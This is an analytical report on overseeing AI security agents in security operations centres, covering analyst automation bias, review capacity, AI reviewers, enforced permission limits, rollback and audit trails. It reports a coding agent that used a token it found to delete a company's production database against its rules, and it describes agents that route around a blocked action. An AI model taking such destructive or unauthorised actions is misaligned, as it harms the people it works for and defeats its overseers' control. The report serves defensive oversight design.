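The bottom row matters most for oversight. Each analyst saw one such email, so the figures correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points. The warning about accuracy did not prevent it. The agent had cleared 20 emails in each queue, so an analyst who took the 95% figure seriously should have expected one of them to be malicious.

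The order of the emails may explain part of the gap. The aware group saw the cleared emails last, while the control group saw them at random points. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without the verdicts. Including it in the comparison of errors could have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono left it out.

The verdict made no clear difference to how often analysts wrongly judged an email malicious. Bono concludes that they did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, noting that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. But the 54% should still worry a company that wants people to approve containment, because if isolating a laptop had required these analysts' approval, more than half of the wrong isolations would have gone ahead. The planted false verdicts covered only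 five emails, which may have been unusually suspicious, since the control group also misjudged about half of them.

Agreeing with the agent also reduced false alarms. Analysts who saw its verdicts wrongly flagged 14% of the ordinary harmless emails, compared with 35% in the control group.

### Should the agent close harmless reports alone?

Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it considers harmless and show analysts only the rest, as the product already does. The trial's best-known result, up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute of analyst time, depends on this arrangement. No analyst in the trial worked that way, and Bono calculated the figure from the analysts' speed and accuracy on the flagged emails, assuming the agent made no mistakes. If the agent misses one malicious email in five and the queue contains more malicious emails, the gain falls to 3.1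 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from skipping the emails the agent cleared, and 17% from its verdicts and explanations.

Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent clears 20 of them. Nobody looks at those 20, and analysts wrongly clear about ten of the other 80, so the company catches 70. The control group, which worked without AI, caught 79 in 100. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates the drop at four points, which is not statistically significant. He infers that the productivity gain comes with no loss of protection, but the trial is too small to establish that, because it could easily miss a real loss of several points.

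Analysts caught 54% of the wrong dismissals. At that rate, having them review the cleared emails would recover about 11 of the 20 wrongly dismissed in this example. This counts against his other claim, that such a review would achieve little because analysts mostly agree with the agent.

Another reading of the same result is that approval is a weak safeguard for dismissals, so a company should take a random sample of them and have analysts judge it without seeing the verdict. Suppose the agent clears 1,000 emails and 50 of them are malicious, the same 5% as in the trial. Reviewing all 1,000 with the verdicts visible would find about 27 malicious emails and take 30 hours. Reviewing 200 blind would find about eight of the ten malicious emails in the sample and take eight hours. (Bono's table labels its times as seconds, but they only make sense as minutes, with about 50 for a whole queue.)

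Analysts find slightly more missed attacks per hour in the blind review, but it is mainly useful for estimating how many attacks the agent dismisses. Analysts swayed by the agent's verdicts would underestimate that number. However, at the control group's error rate, analysts in the blind review would also wrongly flag about 66 of the 190 harmless emails, and someone more senior would have to settle about 75 cases before the company had a usable estimate.

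A company can follow both readings by letting the agent close reports alone and having people review a sample of them. This seems reasonable for phishing reports, which are numerous and mostly harmless. It is harder to defend for rare, serious alerts, such as an attacker gaining administrator rights, because a person could judge every one without seeing the agent's verdict.

### What analysts checked in a working SOC

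Bono's analysts used the agent once, for about an hour. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) covers fourteen months in the SOC of a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built the team an agent that could look things up but not change anything. In the final months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets, the SOC's records of individual alerts. Three of the six handled 100 of the tickets.

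The analysts used the agent mainly to collect evidence and draft the closing report. The agent checked whether an outside address had a bad reputation, found which machine had contacted that address and identified the machine's owner. Analysts kept some or all of the agent's text in 91% of tickets, but they accepted its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%.

Analysts most wanted to check whether the agent's lookups were real. At first the agent reported results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks. One insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then attached a screenshot of each source page, which the text-only model could not have invented. In the last four weeks of the records, analysts used the agent on almost half of the SOC's tickets. A screenshot proves that the agent ran a search, but not that it searched the right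 machine or the right hour. Searching the wrong machine or hour was a likely cause of missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH.

Easier checking can also increase reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who reviewed work that an AI agent had done on a computer. Participants missed small but important errors in the usual log of the agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

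The university analysts caught some of the agent's mistakes. The agent once named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. In another ticket, the agent described a malware sample from the alert's reference links as if it were on the university's machine.

But analysts made the verdict less serious on 34 of the 36 tickets they changed. The agent had called the other two uncertain. Analysts agreed with all 38 of the agent's harmless verdicts. Banstola and colleagues did not have anyone judge the tickets independently, so all 38 may have been correct. The same pattern would also appear if analysts examined the alerts the agent called threats but accepted its harmless verdicts without scrutiny.

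Many of the downgrades had a good explanation. Fifteen of them concerned the same alert about a tunnelling service, which looks suspicious on most networks but is ordinary on one where students run their own devices. The agent could not look that up.

Banstola and colleagues believe the analysts' behaviour eases concerns about over-trust. The study supports this for accusations, but it contains almost no evidence about wrong dismissals. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, and they knew they were in an experiment and would answer for the result. They might be less careful with a product their managers had approved.

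### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less carefully because it is usually right. It is closely related to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Complacency is partly a rational use of time. If 95% of dismissals are correct, 19 out of 20 careful checks find nothing, and the proportion is likely to be much higher in a real alert queue.

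Experience makes reviewers less likely to accept a system's mistakes, but they still accept some. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

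Other studies have found weaker effects. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), many experiments that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work in their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examining tissue images abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That figure is not comparable with Bono's 46%, because the 560 include cases where the advice was right. Bono's analysts were also professionals doing familiar work for pay, and the gap was still large.

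To make review effective, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends, among other remedies for complacency, that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* supports this with two experiments on legal judgements, in which people who judged first were more accurate than people who had already seen wrong AI advice. Judging first doesn't prevent every error, since the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also did so and sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. A SOC could therefore keep both answers and send disagreements to a second analyst. Reviewers can still see the agent's evidence before they judge, but if they see nothing else, they may miss what the agent missed.

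Another remedy is for the SOC to plant known attacks in the reviewers' queue, written up as harmless in the agent's usual style, and count how many the reviewers catch. This gives reviewers a reason to keep looking and gives the company a measured catch rate. A reliable estimate needs a fair number of cases, because 16 catches out of 20 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 56 to 94%. A simpler warning sign, also from Ghanem, is a person who never overrules an agent known to make mistakes, because that person is not reviewing it.

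Analysts also need regular practice without the tool, or they may lose the skill to judge its work. By the end of the university study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A company can schedule some alerts for people to investigate by hand and track how many attacks they find. Ghanem bases his advice on research into other kinds of automation and reports no experiment of his own, so the size of the benefit in a SOC is unknown.

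Analysts may not welcome reviewing an agent's work. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be done entirely by humans or fully automated, with little desire for shared arrangements such as approving what an agent proposes.

### How many approvals fit into an hour?

Even an alert analyst can examine only a limited number of approvals in an hour. The limit depends on how long each one takes, and the available figures for that time vary widely.

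| Work | Minutes per case | Cases per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a reported email (Bono) | 2 to 2.3 | 26 to 30 |
| Closing a university ticket with the agent's draft (Banstola and colleagues) | 7.6 to 20.6 | 3 to 8 |
| Investigating an alert (Prophet Security's survey) | 75 | fewer than 1 |

A request to isolate a machine is more like a university ticket than a phishing report, because the analyst must both understand the evidence and find out what the isolation would interrupt. Ten minutes per request, or six an hour, is a reasonable planning figure. It may be somewhat pessimistic, since the university times include waiting for the agent and any interruptions. But those times come from experienced analysts who chose their own tickets, and six an hour leaves no time for breaks or other work.

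At about 10 minutes each, the 76 daily reviews in Canale's simulation of a 200-person company would take almost 13 hours, or more than one and a half shifts. An analyst who approves 60 containments an hour spends one minute on each, half the time Bono's analysts spent on an email.

Careful approval also gives attackers more time. If three requests arrive together and are reviewed one at a time for ten minutes each, the third is answered after half an hour. By then, the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data has already reached a second machine. Ghanem proposes letting the agent act alone within an action envelope and having people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. He predicts that at high volume this would catch more mistakes than requiring approval for every action, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

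### The coincident-failure ratio

A reviewer adds little protection if they miss the same attacks as the agent. Suppose an agent wrongly dismisses 10% of attacks, and its reviewer misses 20% of the attacks in a separate test. Only 2% of attacks will get past both if the reviewer also misses just 20% of the ones the agent dismissed. In practice, a well-disguised attack may get past both, and reading the agent's explanation may make the reviewer more likely to repeat its error.

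Ghanem proposes a measure of this, the coincident-failure ratio:

coincident-failure ratio = reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors ÷ reviewer's miss rate on independently planted errors

A ratio of 1 means that multiplying the two miss rates gives the correct share of attacks that get past both the agent and the reviewer. If the ratio is 2.7, the reviewer in the example misses 54% of the attacks that the agent dismissed, and 5.4% of all attacks get past both instead of 2%. A ratio below 1 would be ideal, because the reviewer would be especially good at catching what the agent misses.

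The reasoning comes from older work on software reliability. Let *b(x)* be the chance that the agent gets case *x* wrong, and *t(x)* the chance that the reviewer then fails to notice. If the two fail independently on any given case, the overall chance that both fail is

E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average over all cases and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the cases that are hard for the agent also tend to be hard for the reviewer. Multiplying the two averages leaves out the covariance. Ghanem developed the measure for AI systems that write software and those that check it, but he applies the same logic to human reviewers.

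Dividing the 46% in Microsoft's trial by the 17% gives about 2.7, but this is only analogous to a coincident-failure ratio. The agent had made no real errors on those emails, and the two percentages come from different groups of analysts judging the same kind of email, so the 2.7 reflects the effect of working with the agent's verdicts and ordering. With so few analysts, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 5. The same calculation for wrong accusations gives about 1.1.

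To measure the real ratio, a company would need attacks that its agent had dismissed. It could collect these from later incident investigations or staged attacks, but ordinary alerts would supply them slowly because so few are real attacks. It would then give them to reviewers along with independently planted attacks. The company should report both miss rates as well as the ratio, because a reviewer who misses 90% of each kind has a perfect ratio of 1.

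### A second AI model as the reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can check every dismissal, so it could avoid the limit on approvals per hour. But it may miss the same mistakes as the agent. In ALERT-BENCH, asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions worse, and *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a possible reason. It tested 14 open models on the same errors, placed once in the user's message and once in the model's own answer. On average, the models were 64.5% less successful at correcting an error when it appeared to be their own. These were mostly older models without extended reasoning, and adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference.

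This suggests giving the agent's verdict to a separate reviewer. But when Tsui presented real model errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Presenting errors this way therefore helps much less with a model's natural mistakes than with planted ones, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

A second review may catch more errors if a different model does it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small outside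 model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The test did not include security alerts.

Buying the second model from another vendor doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between different kinds of AI judge from different vendors.

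Like the analysts in Microsoft's trial, AI reviewers can be too ready to accept that something is safe. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had 11 model configurations look for vulnerabilities in code that came with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely reported that a safety check was present, and others that one was missing. Compared with true notes about the same code, the false assurances cut the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check.

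The models could often spot the false assurances but did not check for them. When Liu and Gao asked one model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Verifying the claims first and showing the model which ones had failed raised its detection of vulnerabilities from 54% to 66% on new cases where the notes gave false assurances. A second model improved by only half as much, and that improvement could be due to chance. A SOC could do the equivalent by breaking a dismissal into claims, such as "the file has a valid signature" or "no other machine contacted this server", and having the reviewer check each one against the logs.

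Some of those checks don't need a language model. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, gave two AI verifiers 24 files of network evidence, each with a planted defect such as an outdated snapshot or output from the wrong command. Both verifiers accepted all 24 files. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24, but the researchers had written it for exactly those defects, and it would not detect others.

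A SOC could write a similar rule for the most common trap in ALERT-BENCH, blocking the dismissal of any alert for which every search came back empty. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, this rule would have sent analysts between four and five harmless alerts for every wrong dismissal it stopped.

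## Which limits can be enforced, and can a wrong action be undone?

People who review an agent's work miss many of its mistakes, so a company also needs limits that hold when nobody notices a mistake. It can enforce limits such as which machines the agent can reach, how many it can isolate in an hour and how long an isolation lasts, if software outside the model applies them. A wrongly isolated laptop is usually easy to reconnect, but reconnecting a server doesn't bring back the orders the company lost while the server was offline.

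### Why an instruction is not a limit

A company can write "never isolate a server without approval" into an agent's instructions. The model's next action then depends on that sentence as well as the alerts, logs and emails in the case. The instruction may make an unapproved isolation less likely, but it can't block one that the model requests. With an enforced limit, the endpoint tool rejects any request to isolate a server without approval.

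*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups with a single request, in nine seconds. Crane, who wrote it, founded PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 he was using Cursor, a coding tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data.

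The agent's written instructions included rules against guessing and against destructive commands that the user had not requested. The second rule, as the agent quoted it afterwards, covered commands in git, a tool for managing code, and did not mention databases. Crane reasonably thinks the rule should have applied anyway. But a written rule depends on how the model interprets it. An agent cannot use a token that only permits managing web addresses to delete a database, however the model interprets its rules.

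Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before deleting data, but the programming interface the agent used deleted it immediately. Crane says Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious. They agree that this token gave far more access than the task needed. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes.

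This was a coding agent, but the lesson about credentials also applies to security agents. An agent's authority includes whatever it can do with any password or token it can find, and security agents routinely search through files and logs.

### SOCpilot: checking a plan against policy

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) compared written instructions with an outside check on real security incidents. It used 200 closed cases from the SOC of a financial-sector organisation. For each case, a model received the evidence and a list of five possible actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator passwords, block an outside address and restore a machine. The model wrote a response plan for an analyst to review, but could not carry out any of it.

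A separate program then checked the plan against four rules. The first requires isolating a machine when the logs show a particular sign that an attacker is controlling it remotely. The second requires someone to collect evidence before restoring a machine. The last two require approval to isolate a machine and to restore one. The program adds missing steps, removes unapproved actions and records each change. For example, if a plan consists only of restoring a machine, the program adds evidence collection and then removes the restoration because it has no approval. The program contains no language model, so the same plan always gets the same result.

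Two models each planned a response to every incident twice, once with the rules in their instructions and once without. With the rules, the share of plans that contained a violation fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Barbieri and colleagues do not establish why. Most of the violations were unapproved restorations, so the rules may have made Claude more likely to suggest restoring machines by mentioning it.

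The program removed all 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations) from the 800 plans. No plan lost a step that the human analysts had taken in the same case, but this may not show that the check is harmless. The researchers had no real approval records and inferred approval from the analysts' recorded work. The models also proposed exactly 431 restorations and 35 isolations that the analysts had not carried out, so it seems that an action counted as approved if the analyst had taken it. If so, the program could not have removed any of the analysts' steps. This would also explain why the analysts themselves had no violations.

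The 87% also needs careful interpretation, because an analyst who reads a plan that suggests restoring a machine could still ask for approval, whereas an agent might restore it without permission. SOCpilot has a setting that sends such actions to a person instead of deleting them, which a working SOC would probably prefer. The main test never triggered the first two rules, so it provides little evidence of whether the program can repair a plan with a missing or badly ordered step. The test does give a good reason not to accept a vendor's system prompt as evidence of control, since the same text helped one model slightly and made the other much worse.

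### One isolation, check by check

In the earlier example of the infected laptop in the accounts department, suppose the agent is allowed to isolate up to five staff laptops an hour without asking.

The agent needs its own account in the endpoint tool, separate from any analyst's, with as few permissions as possible. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the company's endpoint tool restricts isolation by role and device group, so a customer could limit the agent to staff laptops. But an agent that may isolate laptops can probably also reconnect infected ones, because *Release Machine Isolation*, a documentation page for the automation product BlinkOps, lists "Machine.Isolate" as the permission needed to release a machine.

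A policy check can separate those two actions. Each request first goes to a program that confirms that the target is a staff laptop, the action is isolation and the machine has an open alert, then logs its decision for the audit trail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for deciding on permission at every action instead of trusting an agent for a whole task. An agent that reads a planted instruction halfway through an investigation still has all the credentials it started with. SOCpilot's check on the plan would not be enough for an agent that acts, because the agent might depart from the plan.

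The request then has to fit within the cap. The system can isolate a third laptop within an hour on its own, but a sixth would need a person's approval. Caps are necessary because isolations that each look reasonable can together shut down an office. CSO Online (2026) reports that a SANS Institute paper warns that an attacker could, in certain conditions, use Microsoft's automatic response to disable every user account.

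Choosing what to count is harder. A limit of five laptops an hour still allows 120 a day, so the company needs a daily cap as well. A single isolation can also affect many machines. Microsoft warns that isolating a server that runs its Hyper-V software cuts off every virtual machine on that server. And if five isolated laptops all belong to the payroll team, the company could be unable to pay its staff. Surapani and colleagues name limits on the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the two main gaps in current systems, along with enforcing checks while an agent is running.

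Attackers can exploit a cap too. If the cap is five an hour, an intruder can use it up by setting off alerts on five unimportant laptops, then move to the one they want. The system should therefore page an analyst as soon as the sixth request arrives instead of putting it in a queue.

Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a setting that makes automatic isolation expire, which limits how long a mistake can last. This helps an employee whose laptop the agent isolated by mistake on a Friday night. But if the laptop is infected and nobody has looked at it, the attacker regains access when isolation expires, so an analyst should get a warning beforehand.

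An analyst who finds that the alert was false can normally release the laptop with a click, but only if the laptop can still reach the service that sends the release command. Microsoft warns that machines behind some web proxies may not recover from isolation, and that those that send all their traffic through a VPN (an encrypted link to the company network) lose contact with the service. According to Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support page from a managed provider, someone then has to copy a script onto the machine and run it there as an administrator, which could mean a trip to the office for an employee working from home. The script works for only one machine, expires after three days and needs a fairly recent version of Windows.

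Finally, if the agent starts isolating the wrong machines, an analyst needs a way to stop it that does not rely on its cooperation, such as disabling its account. The analyst may also need to cancel pending requests, because Microsoft's tool keeps trying to isolate an offline laptop for up to three days. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for a human to stop. Permissions and caps therefore have to limit the damage from the first mistake, and a stop button can help prevent later ones.

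### The 2024 CrowdStrike outage

These limits restrict one company's agent, but a vendor can change the behaviour of its product for every customer at once. Vendors can reduce this risk with a staged rollout, which sends an update to a small group of machines first and continues only if they keep working properly.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its endpoint tool without this precaution, crashing Windows machines around the world. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million devices were affected. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines and led to lawsuits.

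CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a new type of detection rule, which had 21 fields, and the software on each computer, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Tests missed this because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the software never needed the missing value. The July update was the first to require a real comparison there. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the update because it was designed to expect the software to supply all 21 values. The software then tried to read past the end of its list of 20. Because part of the software runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

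According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own machines and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike classed the July update as "content", which did not go through these stages, so customers running an older version could still receive the faulty file. CrowdStrike says it trusted the new rules partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked without trouble.

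The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of the others kept crashing and restarting. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online again.

CrowdStrike has since added the missing check on the length of the list, tested each field with real values and introduced staged rollout for content. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the tool can now detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode, and that customers can hold their machines on a chosen content version. Microsoft (2024) announced a way to remotely repair Windows machines that cannot start. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) explains that the company also now requires the security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects.

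No AI agent caused the outage, and CrowdStrike says the update was separate from the tool's AI models. But a vendor can make the same mistake with an agent by releasing new software versions in stages while changing the model, instructions or detection rules for everyone at once. Such changes can matter more than a new software version, because a different model can miss far more attacks, as one did in ALERT-BENCH.

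Staging also works less well for some of an agent's faults than for crashes. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, but when an agent starts dismissing real attacks, the alert queue just looks shorter. A vendor would need to include known attacks in the first stage and check that the updated agent still catches them.

### Tests to ask for

A buyer should test these limits without relying on the model's behaviour, by sending the forbidden request directly from the agent's own account. If a tester instead asks the agent to isolate a server and it declines, the test shows only that the model declined this time. The tests below assume the same cap of five laptops an hour.

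| Limit | Test | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity, minimal permissions | Sign in as the agent, try to isolate a server and disable an administrator's account, then try every other credential the agent could find | The systems reject every attempt |
| Policy check | Send permitted and forbidden requests, including one with an approval for a different machine; then switch the check off | Only permitted requests succeed; with the check off, nothing does |
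| Cap | Request six laptop isolations at once, from two copies of the agent | Five go ahead and the sixth reaches a person |
| Automatic expiry | Isolate a laptop and leave it alone; repeat with its link to the SOC cut | It reconnects on time, and an analyst gets a warning first |
| Staged rollout | Release a deliberately faulty update to a test group | The rollout halts before the next group receives it |
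| Rollback | Isolate one machine of each type, including one on a VPN, and ask the night shift to restore them | Their users can work again within an agreed time |
| Independent stop | Stop the agent partway through a batch of isolations, with some of the laptops offline | No more isolations follow, even when those laptops come back online |

The vendor has to run the staged rollout test, since customers don't control its release system. The company can run the other tests on spare machines and should repeat them after major updates. Passing the tests shows that the limits work as configured, but not that five an hour is a sensible number.

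### What rollback can repair

According to Microsoft's documentation, customers can undo every automatic action taken by automatic attack disruption, a feature that contains attacks without waiting for an analyst. If the feature isolates a laptop by mistake, undoing the isolation repairs most of the harm, because the employee loses some working time and can then carry on.

Reversing an agent's action may not undo its consequences. If an agent isolates the server that controls a production line, an analyst may reconnect the server within ten minutes, but the line may take hours to restart and the material on it may be ruined. A company deciding which actions an agent may take alone should therefore consider how much damage the wrong setting would do in ten minutes or overnight.

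PocketOS eventually got all its data back, but by then its customers had spent a Saturday handing over rental cars without records of who had booked them. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Before PocketOS recovered the data, he also restored a three-month-old backup, which left newer customers with active payments but no accounts.

Some actions that seem safe can destroy evidence investigators need. Restoring an infected machine to a clean state, for example, can erase signs of how the attacker got in and what they took. Barbieri and colleagues wrote their second rule for this reason. The agent's audit trail may show when the agent restored the machine, but it cannot replace evidence that nobody collected beforehand.

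Rolling back an action can also be a mistake. If an analyst mistakes a justified isolation for a false positive and releases the laptop, the attack continues. The company can isolate the laptop again, just as it can reopen an alert that the agent wrongly dismissed, but neither step recovers data that the attacker copied in the meantime.

### Do limits make the agent too slow?

The main argument for autonomy is speed, and a common objection is that companies lose that speed if they add enough safeguards. An executive at the security company Mondoo argues in TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities* that nervous teams add so many layers of manual review that they lose the advantage of automated repair.

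Manual review can delay isolation too long, since even a short queue of approvals can take longer than the attacker needs. But software can check a permission, a machine type or a cap without waiting for anybody, and expiry and rollback add no delay because they happen only after the isolation.

Microsoft reports that its automatic isolation cut off a compromised computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds after the first detection. The system spent 102 of those seconds connecting the alerts and choosing a response, and the other 26 isolating the computer. This feature already has several of the limits described above, since it isolates only workstations, releases them automatically after a time and lets an analyst release them sooner. Two minutes is well within the average breakout time that CrowdStrike reported, but too slow for the fastest one. QNET is a single success that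 the vendor chose to publish, so it isn't evidence of typical performance.

Microsoft's system acts only when it is highly confident, and the company says at least 99% of the system's containment decisions are correct. The figure comes from Microsoft's own production data, and trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* points out that an individual customer's rate will depend on the normal activity on its network. The system also combines specialised models, so its precision is not evidence that an agent running on a general-purpose language model would be as precise, and the agents in Barnes's simulator did far worse.

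The objection is stronger for servers, because if the agent may isolate only laptops, a person has to respond to attacks on the machines where delay does the most harm. Microsoft advises customers against excluding machines from automatic response because exclusions weaken protection. For critical machines, such as the servers that control an organisation's accounts, its endpoint tool can block only certain types and directions of traffic so that the server can keep working. An agent could be allowed to apply this partial block on its own but need approval for full isolation.

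Staged rollout also delays protection against a new attack for the last group of machines. A vendor could reduce this delay by quickly releasing rules that only raise alerts and taking longer over anything that can disconnect a machine. Even the alert-only rules would need some staging, because CrowdStrike's July 2024 update crashed machines although it was only meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques.

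## What must the audit trail record, and can it be trusted?

When an agent makes a mistake despite the limits placed on it, investigators depend on the audit trail, the stored record of the agent's work, to find out what it did and who had allowed it. A good trail can show what the agent saw, what it did and which permission it used, but it can't reliably show why the model chose that action. The trail is trustworthy only if software outside the agent records it and someone other than its keeper can check it.

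### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions a record must meet before an auditor can decide whether an agent followed the rules and, if it did not, who was responsible.

| Condition | What the auditor must establish | How a log can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What the agent did | It shows that the agent isolated a machine, but not which one |
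| Coverage of the whole run | What happened around the action | It omits an earlier request that the policy check refused |
| Checkable rules | Whether the action complied with policy | It has no field for approval |
| Traceable responsibility | Who or what set the action in motion | It names the account that sent the command, but not the agent or person behind it |
| Protected evidence | Whether anyone has changed the record | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

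The need to log an agent's whole run, including blocked attempts, is easy to overlook. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell whether the agent was getting around the policy. Similarly, a security agent might fail to get permission to isolate a server, then block all the server's traffic at the firewall. A log of successful actions would show only an ordinary firewall change.

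Gaps in a log are also ambiguous. A missing approval entry may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each stage so that an auditor can tell the difference, but they regard the problem as unsolved.

### Why one missing field can defeat a large log

Suppose a company's policy requires approval before an agent isolates a server. Its log has ten million entries and records the machine, time and command for every isolation, but not who approved it. An auditor can list every isolation but can't tell whether any of them broke the policy, and more entries of the same kind would not change that.

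Nian and colleagues state this formally. Let *π* be a rule, *F* the set of fields needed to decide whether the agent followed it, and *S* the steps whose entries could supply those fields. If at least one field in *F* is missing from every entry in *S*, then

*π*(*L*) = ⊥

where *L* is the log and ⊥ means "undecidable". An audit therefore has three possible outcomes for each rule: the agent complied, the agent violated it, or nobody can tell from the log. A company that reports only proven violations will make the undecidable cases look like compliance.

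The SOCpilot study ran into this problem, because Barbieri and colleagues had no approval records and had to infer approval from the analysts' work.

If an approval is missing from the log, a company may find it in an email or chat message, but someone could have edited or deleted that message. It is safer to write down the rules first and use them to decide which fields the log needs. This only works for rules that a program can check. A log cannot show whether an agent obeyed an instruction to isolate machines "only when the evidence is strong", because someone has to judge what counts as strong.

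### A model record of one isolation

The following invented record covers the infected laptop in the accounts department. The agent may isolate up to five staff laptops an hour without asking for approval.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Alert 20418 at 14:02: a script from an invoice attachment on laptop 0417 contacted an unknown server. Links to the four log entries the agent read |
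| Queries made | Connections to that server from any machine, 13:00 to 14:02: one result, laptop 0417. Sign-ins by the laptop's user, past 24 hours: 11 results, none from a new location |
| Model and policy version | Exact model version; agent instructions, version 31; containment policy, version 12 |
| Permission used | The agent's own endpoint account, limited to staff laptops; second of five isolations allowed this hour |
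| Approver | Nobody approved this case. The head of security operations approved policy version 12 on 3 November |
| Action | Isolate laptop 0417, requested and sent at 14:03:10 |
| Result | The endpoint tool confirmed the isolation at 14:03:36 |
| Reversal | An analyst released the laptop at 15:10 after tracing the script to a supplier's billing tool; it reconnected at 15:12 |

The audit trail must record queries in this much detail because agents in ALERT-BENCH often dismissed real attacks after a search that found nothing. If the record contained only "no other suspicious activity", an investigator could not see that the agent had searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. The record should also distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.

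The permission field would have been useful in the PocketOS case, because a log that named only the agent would not have shown which token the agent used to delete the database.

When a person approves an action, the record should include what they saw, because the agent's verdict can sway their decision, as it did in Microsoft's trial. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a logging prototype that stores the approval request, the approver's identity and the time. The prototype also records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, as the two can differ if a policy check changes the request.

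The reversal happens an hour after the isolation, so it should be a new entry that points to the original, which should remain unedited. A dismissed alert needs the same kind of record, with "closed as harmless" as the action. Recording the evidence and queries is even more important for a dismissal, because it changes nothing on the machine for an investigator to find later.

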